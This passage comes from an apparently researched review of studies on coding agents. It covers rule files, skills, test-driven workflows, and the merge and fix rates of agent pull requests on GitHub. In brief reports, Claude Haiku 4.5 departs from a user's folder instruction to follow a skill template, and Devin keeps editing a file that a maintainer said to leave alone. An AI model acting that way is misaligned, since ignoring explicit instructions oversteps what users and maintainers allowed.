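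This is some evidence against the common advice to keep a rule file under about 300 lines. But McMillan scored only one very simple rule, so we don't know whether an agent can follow 500 lines of demanding rules. The experiment also had a 30% chance of missing a 10-point effect of file length.

The largest effect appeared within sessions, where the odds that the agent included the comment fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote. An agent that started at 90% and declined steadily at that rate would be at about 84% ten functions later. The real decline was uneven and differed between tasks, and McMillan noticed it only while analysing the data. Compliance also differed by 26 points between refactoring a sidebar and building a new analytics page, two tasks with similar numbers of functions.

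If agents do follow rules less reliably in long sessions, splitting the work into short ones, which Anastasov recommends for other reasons, might help. McMillan didn't compare split and unsplit versions of the same task.

If a team needs a rule followed every time, it can have a program check it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, cites an experiment in which turning written instructions into executable checks raised compliance from 67% to 88%. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also recreated five past agent failures in a personal repository, with and without the rule or check used to remedy each one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those it didn't repeat the mistake even without the remedy. In the fourth, it again left a count in the documentation out of date unless an automated check stopped it.

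This result is only suggestive, since it comes from three runs per condition in one person's repository. But it fits the results on defaults, because a rule can stay in the file after the model has lost the habit it was meant to correct. A team could find outdated rules by removing them one at a time after a model upgrade and checking whether the old mistake returns.

### Random rules and expert rules

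*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether obeying rules improves the code, drawing on 679 rule files from GitHub. About 65% of the 25,532 usable rules in these files were facts about a single project, such as where it keeps a key. Only 3% were safety rules, such as a ban on modifying unrelated files. The experiments used only rules that could also apply to other projects.

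The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. They first ran all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified three times without rules and kept 58 that the agent had solved once or twice, because tasks that it always or never solved would have shown no difference. The study's total of just over 5,000 runs includes these 1,500 preliminary ones.

| Rule file | Share of the 58 tasks solved |
|---|---|
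| None | 50.0% |
| Best-practice rules chosen by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Three random files from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Popular files from GitHub | 60.3% |
| Files for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Files for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| The popular files with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Files originally written for Claude Code | 56.9% |

Random rules did as well as expert ones, and rules for a different kind of programming did slightly better than rules that matched the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any sensible-looking instructions make the model more careful, whatever their content. All seven rule files did better than no rule file, though none of the differences was significant on its own. If the comparisons were independent, all seven would do better by chance less than 1% of the time.

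The seven comparisons weren't independent, because they all used the same runs without rules. If those runs went badly by chance, every rule file would look helpful. There is good reason to suspect they did, because when the researchers measured the agent without rules again on the same 58 tasks, averaging three attempts, it solved 60.3%. With the seven rule files, it averaged 59.6%. In a later experiment on 35 tasks, the agent solved between 69% and 74% without rules and 66% with all 18 expert rules. The data therefore give no reason to prefer expert rules to random ones, and it is doubtful that either helped.

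The number of rules made little difference. The agent solved between 59% and 67% of the tasks with 0 to 50 rules, with no sign of a decline as rules were added. Anthropic's Claude Code team has warned that long lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of its latest models' work, but this experiment used an older model and mixed rules of all kinds.

### Prohibitions and directives

The study's title comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues started with all 18 expert rules, removed one at a time, and reran the 35 tasks. A rule was helpful if the agent solved fewer tasks without it.

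| Rule removed | Change in tasks solved, out of 35 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features | −7 | 0.016 |
| Do not install new dependencies unless necessary | −3 | 0.51 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | −2 | 0.69 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | +3 | 0.51 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | +4 | 0.29 |
| Read the existing tests | +5 | 0.23 |
| Follow the existing code style | +5 | 0.18 |

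Each of the other 11 rules changed the result by at most one task. All three rules that seemed to help were prohibitions, and all four that seemed to hurt were directives. Zhang and colleagues argue that a capable agent already knows how to program, so a directive distracts it, while a prohibition matters only when the agent is about to make a mistake.

These results rest on very small numbers. Only the rule against refactoring had a significant effect by itself, and that effect would not remain significant after correcting for the 18 rules tested. The division between prohibitions and directives also depends on ignoring changes of 5 points or less. The probability of such a division arising by chance is 0.03 with that cut-off but 0.25 with a cut-off of 10 points. An analysis with no cut-off gives 0.13.

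Another test in the same study points the other way. The researchers gave the agent one rule at a time on 17 tasks that it had reliably solved before. The rule against new dependencies was among the three worst, with 4 of the 17 tasks failing. About 2 failed on a rerun with no rules, so the difference could easily be noise, but the result doesn't support the idea that this prohibition is safe. Two of the prohibitions among the 18 rules also showed no benefit in the larger test.

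The refactoring result still deserves attention because, in Zhu and colleagues' experiment on short functions, asking a model to preserve existing code also slightly raised the share of working repairs. But SWE-bench tasks usually need only small fixes, so a rule against refactoring suits them. If the right repair for the date parser were to merge the two helpers, the same rule might lead the agent away from it.

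### Rule files in working projects

A project's own rule file might help more than general advice. To test this, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, assembled 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Four agents attempted each task with no rule file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated using the method its product recommends.

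The developers' files raised the resolve rate by 2.4 points on average, and the generated files lowered it by 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, generated files changed the resolve rate by only half a point. The generated files raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

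Agents generally followed the rule files, so disobedience doesn't explain the lack of improvement. With a rule file, they ran more tests and read more files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the rule file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Part of that difference must come from the projects themselves, since projects whose rule files mention uv are set up to use it. But agents didn't find the relevant code any sooner, even though most of the rule files described the project's layout. GPT-5.2 also used 20% more reasoning tokens with rule files written by developers, perhaps because more instructions make a task harder.

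Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison in July on a smaller scale, with 288 scored runs on 17 tasks from three Python projects. In one condition, the agent had the project's rule file, AGENTS.md, in its context throughout. In another, it could consult a set of documentation pages, which were much longer than the rule file for two of the projects.

| What the agent could read | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
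|---|---|---|
| Neither | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Documentation pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of the differences is significant, but the study could easily have missed a real one. In Khatri's own simulations, a design of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri examined attempts that failed only a few tests, to see whether a fact from the rule file could have made them pass. In one, the agent retried a request after its login had expired, when it should have renewed the login beforehand. In another, it built the required optimisation but introduced a bug. These were design and programming mistakes that a file about code style and build commands could hardly have prevented.

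One file, which warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did seem to change how an agent worked. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and its sessions were about 24% shorter. These results come from five tasks in one project and could be chance, but they suggest why studies disagree about cost. A file can save work by warning about slow tests, or add work by telling the agent to run every test before finishing. Khatri cites Lulla and colleagues (2026), who found that AGENTS.md files made agents faster and reduced the text they produced, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs.

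### Skills and missing steps

A skill file describes a method in more detail than a rule file usually does. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public skills. They wrote ten tasks for each skill, based on what it was supposed to teach, and ran every task with and without the skill. Repeating this with four combinations of model and harness gave 3,920 comparisons.

The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills had a statistically significant benefit, two had a statistically significant harm, and the other 92 had no clear effect. With 98 skills and the usual threshold of 0.05, chance would produce about five significant results, so six isn't much evidence that skills in general matter. The average gain was this small even though the tasks favoured the skills, because the researchers had derived the tasks from the skills' contents.

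Two of the effects are large enough to take seriously. A skill for Viper, a configuration library, raised the score by 17.7 points. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill but in only 20 without it. In the other runs without the skill, they often wrote their own configuration loader, which failed some of the checks. A skill for asynchronous programming in Python lowered the score by 17 points, with a similar drop in all four combinations.

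The benefit of another skill, for the testing tool Vitest, depended on what the agent did without it. Codex with GPT-5.4 mini installed the project's test tools in four of ten tasks without the skill and in all ten with it, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations installed the tools in nine or ten tasks without the skill, and it gave them no consistent benefit. This supports Anthropic's advice to remove instructions written for older models, at least when the newer model takes the step without being told.

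Skills can also lead agents to depart from the user's instructions. In one task, the user asked for four workflow files in a folder named "ci". A skill contained a very similar template that belonged in a different folder, and Claude Haiku 4.5 put the files in that folder instead. Its score fell from 100% to 12.5% because the checks looked for files in the folder the user had named. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, agents usually gave skills the lowest priority when instructions conflicted, but Haiku may not have recognised this as a conflict because the template looked like an example of what the user wanted.

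Han and colleagues loaded each skill explicitly, so the agent never had to decide whether to use it, though it often has to in everyday work. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) similarly distinguishes the support a skill describes from the support an agent uses during a task. If the agent doesn't use a skill, it gets no help from it but also avoids being misled by its template.

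### Reconciling the results

Zhang and colleagues' choice of tasks explains much of the difference between their gain of nearly 14 points and the other findings. They used 58 tasks, so the gain amounts to eight tasks. If the rules made no difference to the other 442 tasks in the benchmark, the overall gain would be 1.6 points. That is close to the 2.4 points that Gloaguen and colleagues found for developers' files, even without allowing for the unusually low result without rules.

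A task's difficulty also depends on the agent. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted in Khatri's study, six were borderline for one agent but always or never solved by the other. A rule can change the result only on borderline tasks, so two studies of the same rule file with different agents may reach different conclusions.

A typical rule file or skill therefore seems to change the resolve rate by a few points at most, and the studies are too small to show in which direction. Individual instructions can matter much more when they supply a step or fact that the agent lacks. For the date parser, "handle edge cases" adds little for a current model, but "The tax office rejects reports dated 29 February unless they use the long format" could decide whether the fix is correct, and the agent couldn't infer it from the code. None of these studies tested facts written for a particular task,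 which Khatri names as an open question.

### Test-driven development

Test-driven development is a useful example of a prescribed method because its steps are definite. A developer writes a test for behaviour the program lacks, runs it and sees it fail. They then write enough code to make it pass, and tidy the code while checking that the test still passes. For the date parser, the agent would first write a test that enters 29 February. Seeing it fail would confirm that the test detects the bug. Goel and colleagues found that agents seldom do this unprompted.

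In *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 research records. They warn against confusing an agent's instructions, its behavior and its results. An agent told to use test-driven development may not do so, and even if it does, it may not solve more tasks.

In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave such instructions to Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open-weight model that they had compressed to run on consumer hardware. The model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In a third condition, it also received a short guide and a map showing which existing tests covered which files.

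| Outcome | No added instructions | Test-driven instructions | Test-driven instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Share of existing tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Share of patches that broke any test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The instructions to follow a long procedure raised the share of broken tests from 6.08% to 9.94% and did not help the model solve more tasks. Alonso and colleagues think the procedure took up space the model needed for code and encouraged more ambitious changes. They also think a small model benefits more from knowing which tests to run than from a description of how to work.

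However, most of the increase in regressions comes from a few patches that broke every test. The researchers list four such patches with the test-driven instructions, which broke 683 tests in all, and two without the instructions, which broke 402. Excluding these six patches, the regression rate would be about 1.6% with the instructions and 1.8% without. A single mistake, such as a failed import, can break hundreds of tests, so the number of broken tests exaggerates how many separate errors the model made. Two of the four patches with the instructions were also on tasks where the model had produced no patch without them.

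About the same number of patches broke at least one test in each condition. The study therefore shows that the instructions didn't help this model, but it is only weak evidence that they did harm. The map's benefit also depends partly on the same few patches. Alonso and colleagues didn't run significance tests, and they say stronger models may respond differently.

*From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a much fuller version of the method. Agents built 20 web applications from written descriptions. Every agent received the same list of acceptance tests, which describe what a user should be able to do. With the test-driven workflow, agents could also start the application, have a model try each test in a browser, and repair whatever failed. They did this after each feature, after building the whole application, or whenever they chose.

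| Model writing the code | Model running the tests | No workflow | After each feature | After the whole application | When the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

The percentages are the share of the final acceptance testing that the applications passed, with half credit for partial success. The workflow raised Sonnet's score by 15 to 24 points but didn't consistently help Qwen3.5, a weaker model by general measures of coding ability. But Qwen3.5 started from a higher score in this experiment, so it had less room to improve.

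The main problem was unreliable feedback. When Qwen3.5 ran the tests, it often clicked on the wrong thing and reported the error as a fault in the application. It reported failure in 56% of test runs, and the system abandoned nearly half of the features after repeated attempts to fix them. When Sonnet ran the tests instead, the failure rate fell to 21% and the system abandoned 12% of features. Qwen3.5 still wrote all the code. Its scores improved with every version of the workflow, although only the improvement in the last column was clearly significant.

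These results may overstate the gains, because the researchers used the same human-written tests to guide repairs and to score the finished applications. Agents with the workflow could correct their work against those tests before it was scored, with up to five rounds of repairs in the first two versions. The experiment shows that agents benefit from working tests and a chance to act on them, but it doesn't show that writing tests before code is better than writing them afterwards, because every agent had the tests from the start.

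This helps explain why the two studies differ. Alonso and colleagues' instructions described a procedure and left the model to work out which tests mattered, whereas Liang and colleagues supplied the tests and a way to run them. A skill for test-driven development in *SWE-Skills-Bench* is closer to Alonso and colleagues' instructions. It changed scores by −3.4 to +13 points in the four combinations, and the average gain of 2.1 points wasn't significant.

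Writing a test first also helps only if the test is correct. If an agent believes that 2100 is a leap year, it will write a test that expects the parser to accept 29 February 2100, see it fail, and then break a correct parser to make it pass. A developer who supplies the expected answers for a few difficult dates gives the agent information that the procedure alone doesn't provide.

### Rules that help reviewers

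These experiments measure whether the agent follows the rules, whether its code passes the tests, and how much it costs to run. They don't measure how easy the changes are to review, which is often what a rule is meant to improve. For example, AGENTS.md might tell the agent to leave unrelated fixes for a follow-up pull request. If that rule cut the date parser pull request from nine files to two, the reviewer would have seven fewer files to read. But the leap-year test would pass either way, so an experiment that scored only the test would show no effect from the rule.

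Zhang and colleagues measured how the rule against refactoring unrelated code affected the number of tasks the agent solved, not the size of its patches. Even if the gain of seven tasks was partly luck, the rule might reliably make patches smaller. Conversely, a higher obedience score in *Harness-IF* doesn't mean that reviewers benefit, because an agent can follow a rule about the format of its summary and still leave out what the reviewer needs to know.

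Some of the extra cost may also bring benefits that the resolve rate doesn't measure. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, the additional tests that agents ran rarely changed whether a patch was correct, but a reviewer might trust a patch more after seeing the results. Similarly, if the agent commits its failing test before the fix, a reviewer can run the test on that commit without removing the fix first.

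## Observation of agent pull requests on GitHub

On GitHub, a project's maintainers decide whether an agent's change is good enough, whereas most of the experiments used tests to judge this. Researchers can see what an agent's pull request changed, what reviewers wrote about it and whether it was merged, but they rarely know what the user told the agent to do.

### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the dataset behind most of this research. The dataset contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, made by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. The collection stops at 1 August 2025. It also includes comments, reviews and commits for 33,596 of the pull requests, which come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity).

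Researchers identify agent pull requests by the marks agents leave. Codex, Copilot and Cursor use distinctive branch names, such as ones beginning with "codex/", and Devin has its own account. Claude Code is usually identified by a line naming Claude as co-author. If a developer removes these marks, the pull request is counted as human. This makes comparisons between agent and human pull requests less reliable, and the problem probably grows as agents spread. Robbes and others (2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of GitHub projects had used coding agents by February 2026.

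The agent group is also mixed. Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, while those by Codex and Claude Code appear under the developer's own name. That developer may have corrected the code or discarded worse attempts before anyone else saw it.

The agents in AIDev also ran models from mid-2025 or earlier, several generations behind current ones. Many studies published in 2026 still rely on AIDev's pull requests.

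### Size compared with human pull requests

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 closed agent pull requests with 6,135 closed human ones.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Share merged | 76.8% | 82.8% |
| Median lines changed | 90 | 88 |
| Median files changed | 3 | 4 |
| Median directories changed | 1 | 2 |

The difference in lines is not statistically significant. Both medians are about four times the 22 lines that Kudrjavets and colleagues found in their older sample of merged pull requests, so size may depend more on the projects and period sampled than on whether an agent wrote the code.

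*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, July 2026) made a closer comparison by matching 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from the same popular Python repositories and periods, using data up to November 2025. The number of changed lines again did not differ significantly. Agents' pull requests touched slightly fewer files and were merged slightly sooner. They received more comments on average (2.24 against 1.54), but the median was one comment in both groups.

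The agents behind these averages differ. If you picked one merged pull request by Claude Code and one by a human from the matched sample, Claude Code's would be longer about 64% of the time. The figure is 63% for Devin and 41% for Copilot. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers may give Claude Code broader tasks, but a habit of over-editing would produce the same figures. They also cite a study by Popescu and others of about 110,000 pull requests, in which agents did change more code than humans.

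None of these studies measures scope, because none compares the change with what the task required. The agents' most common tasks in the Python projects were documentation, dependency updates and tests. Nobody has checked whether such tasks need fewer lines than the average human pull request. If they do, agents whose pull requests were as large as human ones were changing more than necessary.

### Size and acceptance

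Agents' merged pull requests are usually smaller than their unmerged ones. Among fixes for slow code, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found a median of 90 changed lines in merged pull requests and 159 in rejected ones. Size still predicted the outcome after the researchers controlled for the cause of the slowness, the project's popularity and whether the change included tests. But the control variables together explained little of the variation in outcomes.

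*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports the same pattern across all kinds of tasks. Unmerged pull requests changed more lines and files and failed more automated checks than merged ones. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. Farrag cites another analysis, by Destefanis and others, which found that larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent.

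*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* found no significant relationship between the number of files or directories and merging after controlling for the number of commits. Each extra commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging. The number of commits may partly reflect how difficult a change was for its author, so difficulty could explain some of the apparent effect of size.

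Even a consistent difference in size wouldn't show that making a change smaller gets it accepted, because easier tasks produce smaller changes and also give maintainers less to object to. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found high merge rates for corrected typos, documentation and build settings, and lower ones for new functions and work on AI features. They also describe two Codex pull requests in a project called Kiln. A narrow change to the test configuration merged within about a day, while a broad change took two weeks and several revisions, but the two differed in the kind of work as well as in size.

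Projects also differ in the size of the changes they receive and in how readily they merge them. Suppose one project merges 90% of agents' pull requests and another merges 50%, regardless of size. The first receives 80 small changes and 20 large ones, and the second receives 20 small and 80 large. Across both projects, 82% of the small changes and 58% of the large ones are merged, although size made no difference in either project.

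In the Python data, Codex had a raw merge rate of 91% and Claude Code 79%. When Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for differences between repositories, the estimates became 73.5% for Codex and 84.3% for Claude Code. This reversed the order, but the adjusted difference was not significant.

AIDev also lacks most of the agents' instructions. It has pull request descriptions, commits and linked issues, but it doesn't systematically record the user's prompts or the instructions in the harness. A four-line diff could come from an agent whose user said "change only the parser" or from one that found only four lines to change. Rule files are an exception, since many projects keep them in the repository. Farrag cites Arabat and Sayagh (2026), who found that adding a rule file raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others.

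The size of a pull request affects its review, but the final size also depends on that review. A maintainer who asks for a test makes the diff longer and may then merge it, while a change that keeps failing may grow with each attempt to fix it.

### Reasons for rejection

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. In 35.7% of them, the change had visibly failed, for example because it broke a test or a reviewer reported that it didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, going stale, or being only a trial of the agent. The other 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

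In February 2026, Alam, Mondal and Roy published *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, a similar study of 8,106 bug-fix pull requests. About 65% had merged, 26% had closed without merging, and the rest were still open. The researchers randomly sampled 326 of the closed, unmerged pull requests and assigned each a main reason for not being merged.

| Main reason | Pull requests | Share |
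|---|---|---|
| Another pull request fixed the problem | 72 | 22.1% |
| Tests failed | 59 | 18.1% |
| The fix was wrong or incomplete | 50 | 15.3% |
| Nobody updated it for too long | 30 | 9.2% |
| The problem was unimportant or no longer existed | 26 | 8.0% |
| Reviewers started but didn't finish | 18 | 5.5% |
| Maintainers refused the fix after revisions | 16 | 4.9% |
| Nobody reviewed it | 15 | 4.6% |
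| The maintainer closed it without explanation | 13 | 4.0% |
| Deployment failed | 10 | 3.1% |
| Other | 10 | 3.1% |
| The build failed | 7 | 2.1% |

Failed tests, builds and deployments, together with wrong fixes, account for 126 of the 326, or 39%. That is close to the 35.7% that Peralta and colleagues counted as agent failures.

The share of unmerged fixes that had failed tests depends heavily on the agent. In the sample of Alam and colleagues, it was more than half for Codex, but zero of 18 for Claude Code. An earlier study of Claude Code, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), found that 475 of the agent's 567 pull requests were merged, compared with 516 of 567 by humans. Only about four of the agent's 92 rejected pull requests were turned down for a poor technical approach or poor code.

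Neither of the two larger studies has a category for size or scope. Some maintainers may still have rejected changes for being too broad, but the data could miss this because each pull request received only one label and many were closed without explanation. A reviewer who expects two changed files and finds nine may move on, and the researchers would then record the stale pull request as inactive. In the table above, 92 pull requests went stale, received no review or an unfinished one, were rejected after revisions, or were closed without explanation. Scope could have contributed to any of these, though there is no sign that it was behind most of them. Devin accounts for 27 of the 30 stale pull requests.

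Complaints about scope can also be missing from the statistics because the agent corrects the problem. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a pull request in which Devin changed a file and the maintainer wrote, "Don't edit this file at all". Devin's next version still contained some of the edits, so the maintainer had to ask again. The pull request eventually merged and counts as a success, although a sentence about the file in the original request might have saved two rounds of review.

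Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests, and 79% had neither revisions after feedback nor commits by a reviewer. In 15%, a person had intervened in one of these ways, usually over missing tests, automated checks or the project's conventions rather than the main behaviour of the code. Intervention was common for Copilot (29 of 49 merged pull requests) and almost absent for Codex (1 of 167).

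A quick merge is weak evidence that a change was easy to review. The developer may have examined it before opening the pull request, or nobody may have read it closely. Duma and others (2026) found no recorded human review on 61.4% of agents' pull requests. In *Merged, Not Measured*, only 28% of the merged performance fixes had an approval from anyone other than the author.

### Patches that passed the tests

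Goel and colleagues cited a more controlled study, METR's March 2026 note *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to judge agents' patches that had already passed a benchmark's tests.

Four maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Five models had written the patches, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked in GitHub as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

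The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. Much of that disagreement is probably a matter of judgement, since they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model gets an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its attempts. On this scale, maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, they rejected between half and two thirds of those patches.

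For each refusal, the maintainer chose a main reason.

| Reason | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch didn't solve the issue, or had bugs |
| Breaks other code | The patch touched unrelated code and broke something |
| Code quality | The patch was wordy, or didn't follow the project's standards |

METR charts the split for each model but doesn't give counts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that many refusals were for functional errors rather than style. Many attempts failed the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had only code quality problems with Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models.

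The number of refusals over scope is unknown because scope was not a separate category. An unnecessary edit that broke something would count as breaking other code, while a harmless one would probably count as a code quality problem, along with poor style. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier review of fewer tasks, also didn't treat scope as a separate failure. It checked functionality, tests, documentation, formatting and other code quality problems.

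The March study also removed some scope problems before the maintainers saw them. METR deleted stray debugging files from the patches and asked reviewers to ignore missing tests. Both choices are fair to agents that nobody had told to clean up or write tests, but they make the patches tidier than those a real maintainer would receive. The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, and the reviewers couldn't run the project's usual checks.

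METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards, and it doesn't think its result shows a limit on what agents can do. It could have tested the effect of prompting by giving half of the agents an instruction about scope and sending all the patches to the same reviewers. Because METR recorded how long each review took, the comparison would also have shown whether the instruction saved reviewers time.

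### What reviewers point to

Review comments show more directly what people find missing or excessive in a change. Haider and Zimmermann (2026) sorted the comments on agents' pull requests into twelve themes. The most common was whether the code worked, followed by refactoring, documentation and style.

In October 2026, Farrag examined how often reviewers mention code that a pull request hadn't touched. One reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function already existed in another file, and the reviewer wanted the agent to call it. A reviewer of the date parser might similarly mention the copied helper in the reporting code.

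Farrag used a program to look up the names in 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, from 2,034 repositories, and found that 6.5% of the comments named something outside the change. When the program looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched by coincidence. The program also missed many references. To estimate its error rates, Farrag had three AI models judge a sample of 600 comments, and people checked some of their labels. If those error rates hold generally, the true share is roughly 9%.

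Reviewers pointed to existing code more often in larger repositories, with 35% higher odds when a repository had ten times as many code files. The pattern was similar for human pull requests in the same repositories, and Farrag found no robust difference between agents and humans. This is some evidence against the idea that agents need these pointers because they see only part of a project. A simpler explanation is that a large project has more existing code to mention.

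Such comments can make a change smaller or larger. Calling an existing function may replace 30 new lines with one, while fixing a second copy of a bug adds a file to the diff. Of the files that reviewers named, 10.9% were later added to the same pull request, almost 12 times the rate for other files in the same folders. This doesn't prove that the comments caused the edits, but it suggests that reviewers sometimes want a wider change than the agent made.

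An instruction to touch nothing unrelated could therefore prevent some review comments and cause others. It would have kept Devin out of the file the maintainer wanted left alone, but it wouldn't have pointed the other agent to an existing function. A rule file could mention such functions. Farrag compared agents' pull requests in repositories with and without a rule file, and found no clear sign that having one changed the relationship between a project's size and these comments. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, and it didn't account for the files' contents.

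### Fixes after the merge

A change that merges easily may still be wrong. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a method called SZZ to estimate how often this happens. SZZ finds commits whose messages contain words such as "bug" or "fix", then traces the lines they changed back to the commit that had last edited them, which it treats as the source of the bug.

By this measure, merged agent pull requests introduced bugs slightly less often than human ones throughout the period. The difference was significant only in the last quarter of each project's time with agents, and even then it was very small. SZZ is also unreliable. In an evaluation the researchers cite, only 39% of the commits flagged by the same software had really introduced a bug, and the software missed a third of the commits that had introduced one. Errors this frequent could easily hide a moderate difference in either direction.

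In *Who Finishes the Job?* (September 2026), Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett checked the link between a change and its later fix more carefully. They followed merged pull requests from AIDev for 30 days and looked for later bug-fix pull requests that edited at least one of the same files. Of 4,505 agent pull requests, 22.9% were followed by at least one. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest from the descriptions, commit messages and shared edits. Only 4.5% of the merged pull requests had a later fix that corrected the change itself. The researchers then checked a new sample of the fixes that the model had accepted and agreed with 90% of them.

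The comparison with humans used a shorter period that both groups covered. In that period, 3.7% of agents' merges and 2.3% of humans' merges needed a fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

This seems to conflict with the SZZ result, but a noisy method could miss a difference of about 1.3 percentage points. The studies also cover different projects and periods, and SZZ can find bugs that surface after 30 days. I would give more weight to the study that checked each pair of changes, at least for errors that people notice quickly. Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

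The same agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, and humans opened 27.4%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also looked for warning signs at the time of the merge. Across all projects, changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review activity, including comments, than the rest. But pooling the projects hid the opposite pattern within individual projects, where changes with more review activity were more likely to need a fix.

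Within a project, the number of commits was the clearest sign that a pull request would need a fix. A pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix, even when both changed the same number of files. The researchers used the number of files only as a control, so the study doesn't show whether larger changes needed more fixes.

These fixes differ from follow-up pull requests that engineers plan in advance. Suppose the date-parser fix merges and somebody then finds that it accepts the nonexistent date 29 February 2100. The pull request that corrects this is a fix, because the first change was wrong. If the author and reviewer had instead agreed to remove the copied helper the following week, the second pull request would be a planned follow-up, and the first change could be correct. A team that defers a lot of work will have many planned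 follow-ups even if its code is good.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues aimed to count only corrections. One of their filters kept only bug fixes, so a later refactoring would usually be excluded. A planned follow-up that passed the filter should have been labeled "related touch" instead of "direct fix". The distinction is less clear when an agent knowingly delivers half a fix and completes it later, since the second pull request might look like a correction of the first.

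The 4.5% therefore doesn't measure how often agents leave work for later, and neither does the much larger share with a candidate fix. To measure that, researchers would have to first find promises of later work in pull request descriptions or review comments, then check whether anyone kept them.

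## Company data and maintainers' reports on splitting agent work

When agents produce more code and review slows down, teams often have the agents split the code into smaller pull requests. This should help if each pull request is too large to read comfortably. If there are already too many pull requests, splitting adds more, and if the code is poor, reviewers find the same mistakes spread over more pull requests. Company data give some idea of which of these problems teams have.

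### Review at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' activity. The data cover about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including GitHub activity, calendar entries and work on issues tracked in Jira.

The firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose developers at one firm go from 10 pull requests a month to 14 after getting agents, while developers at firms without agents go from 10 to 11. The estimated effect is three pull requests a month, because one of the extra four would probably have come without agents.

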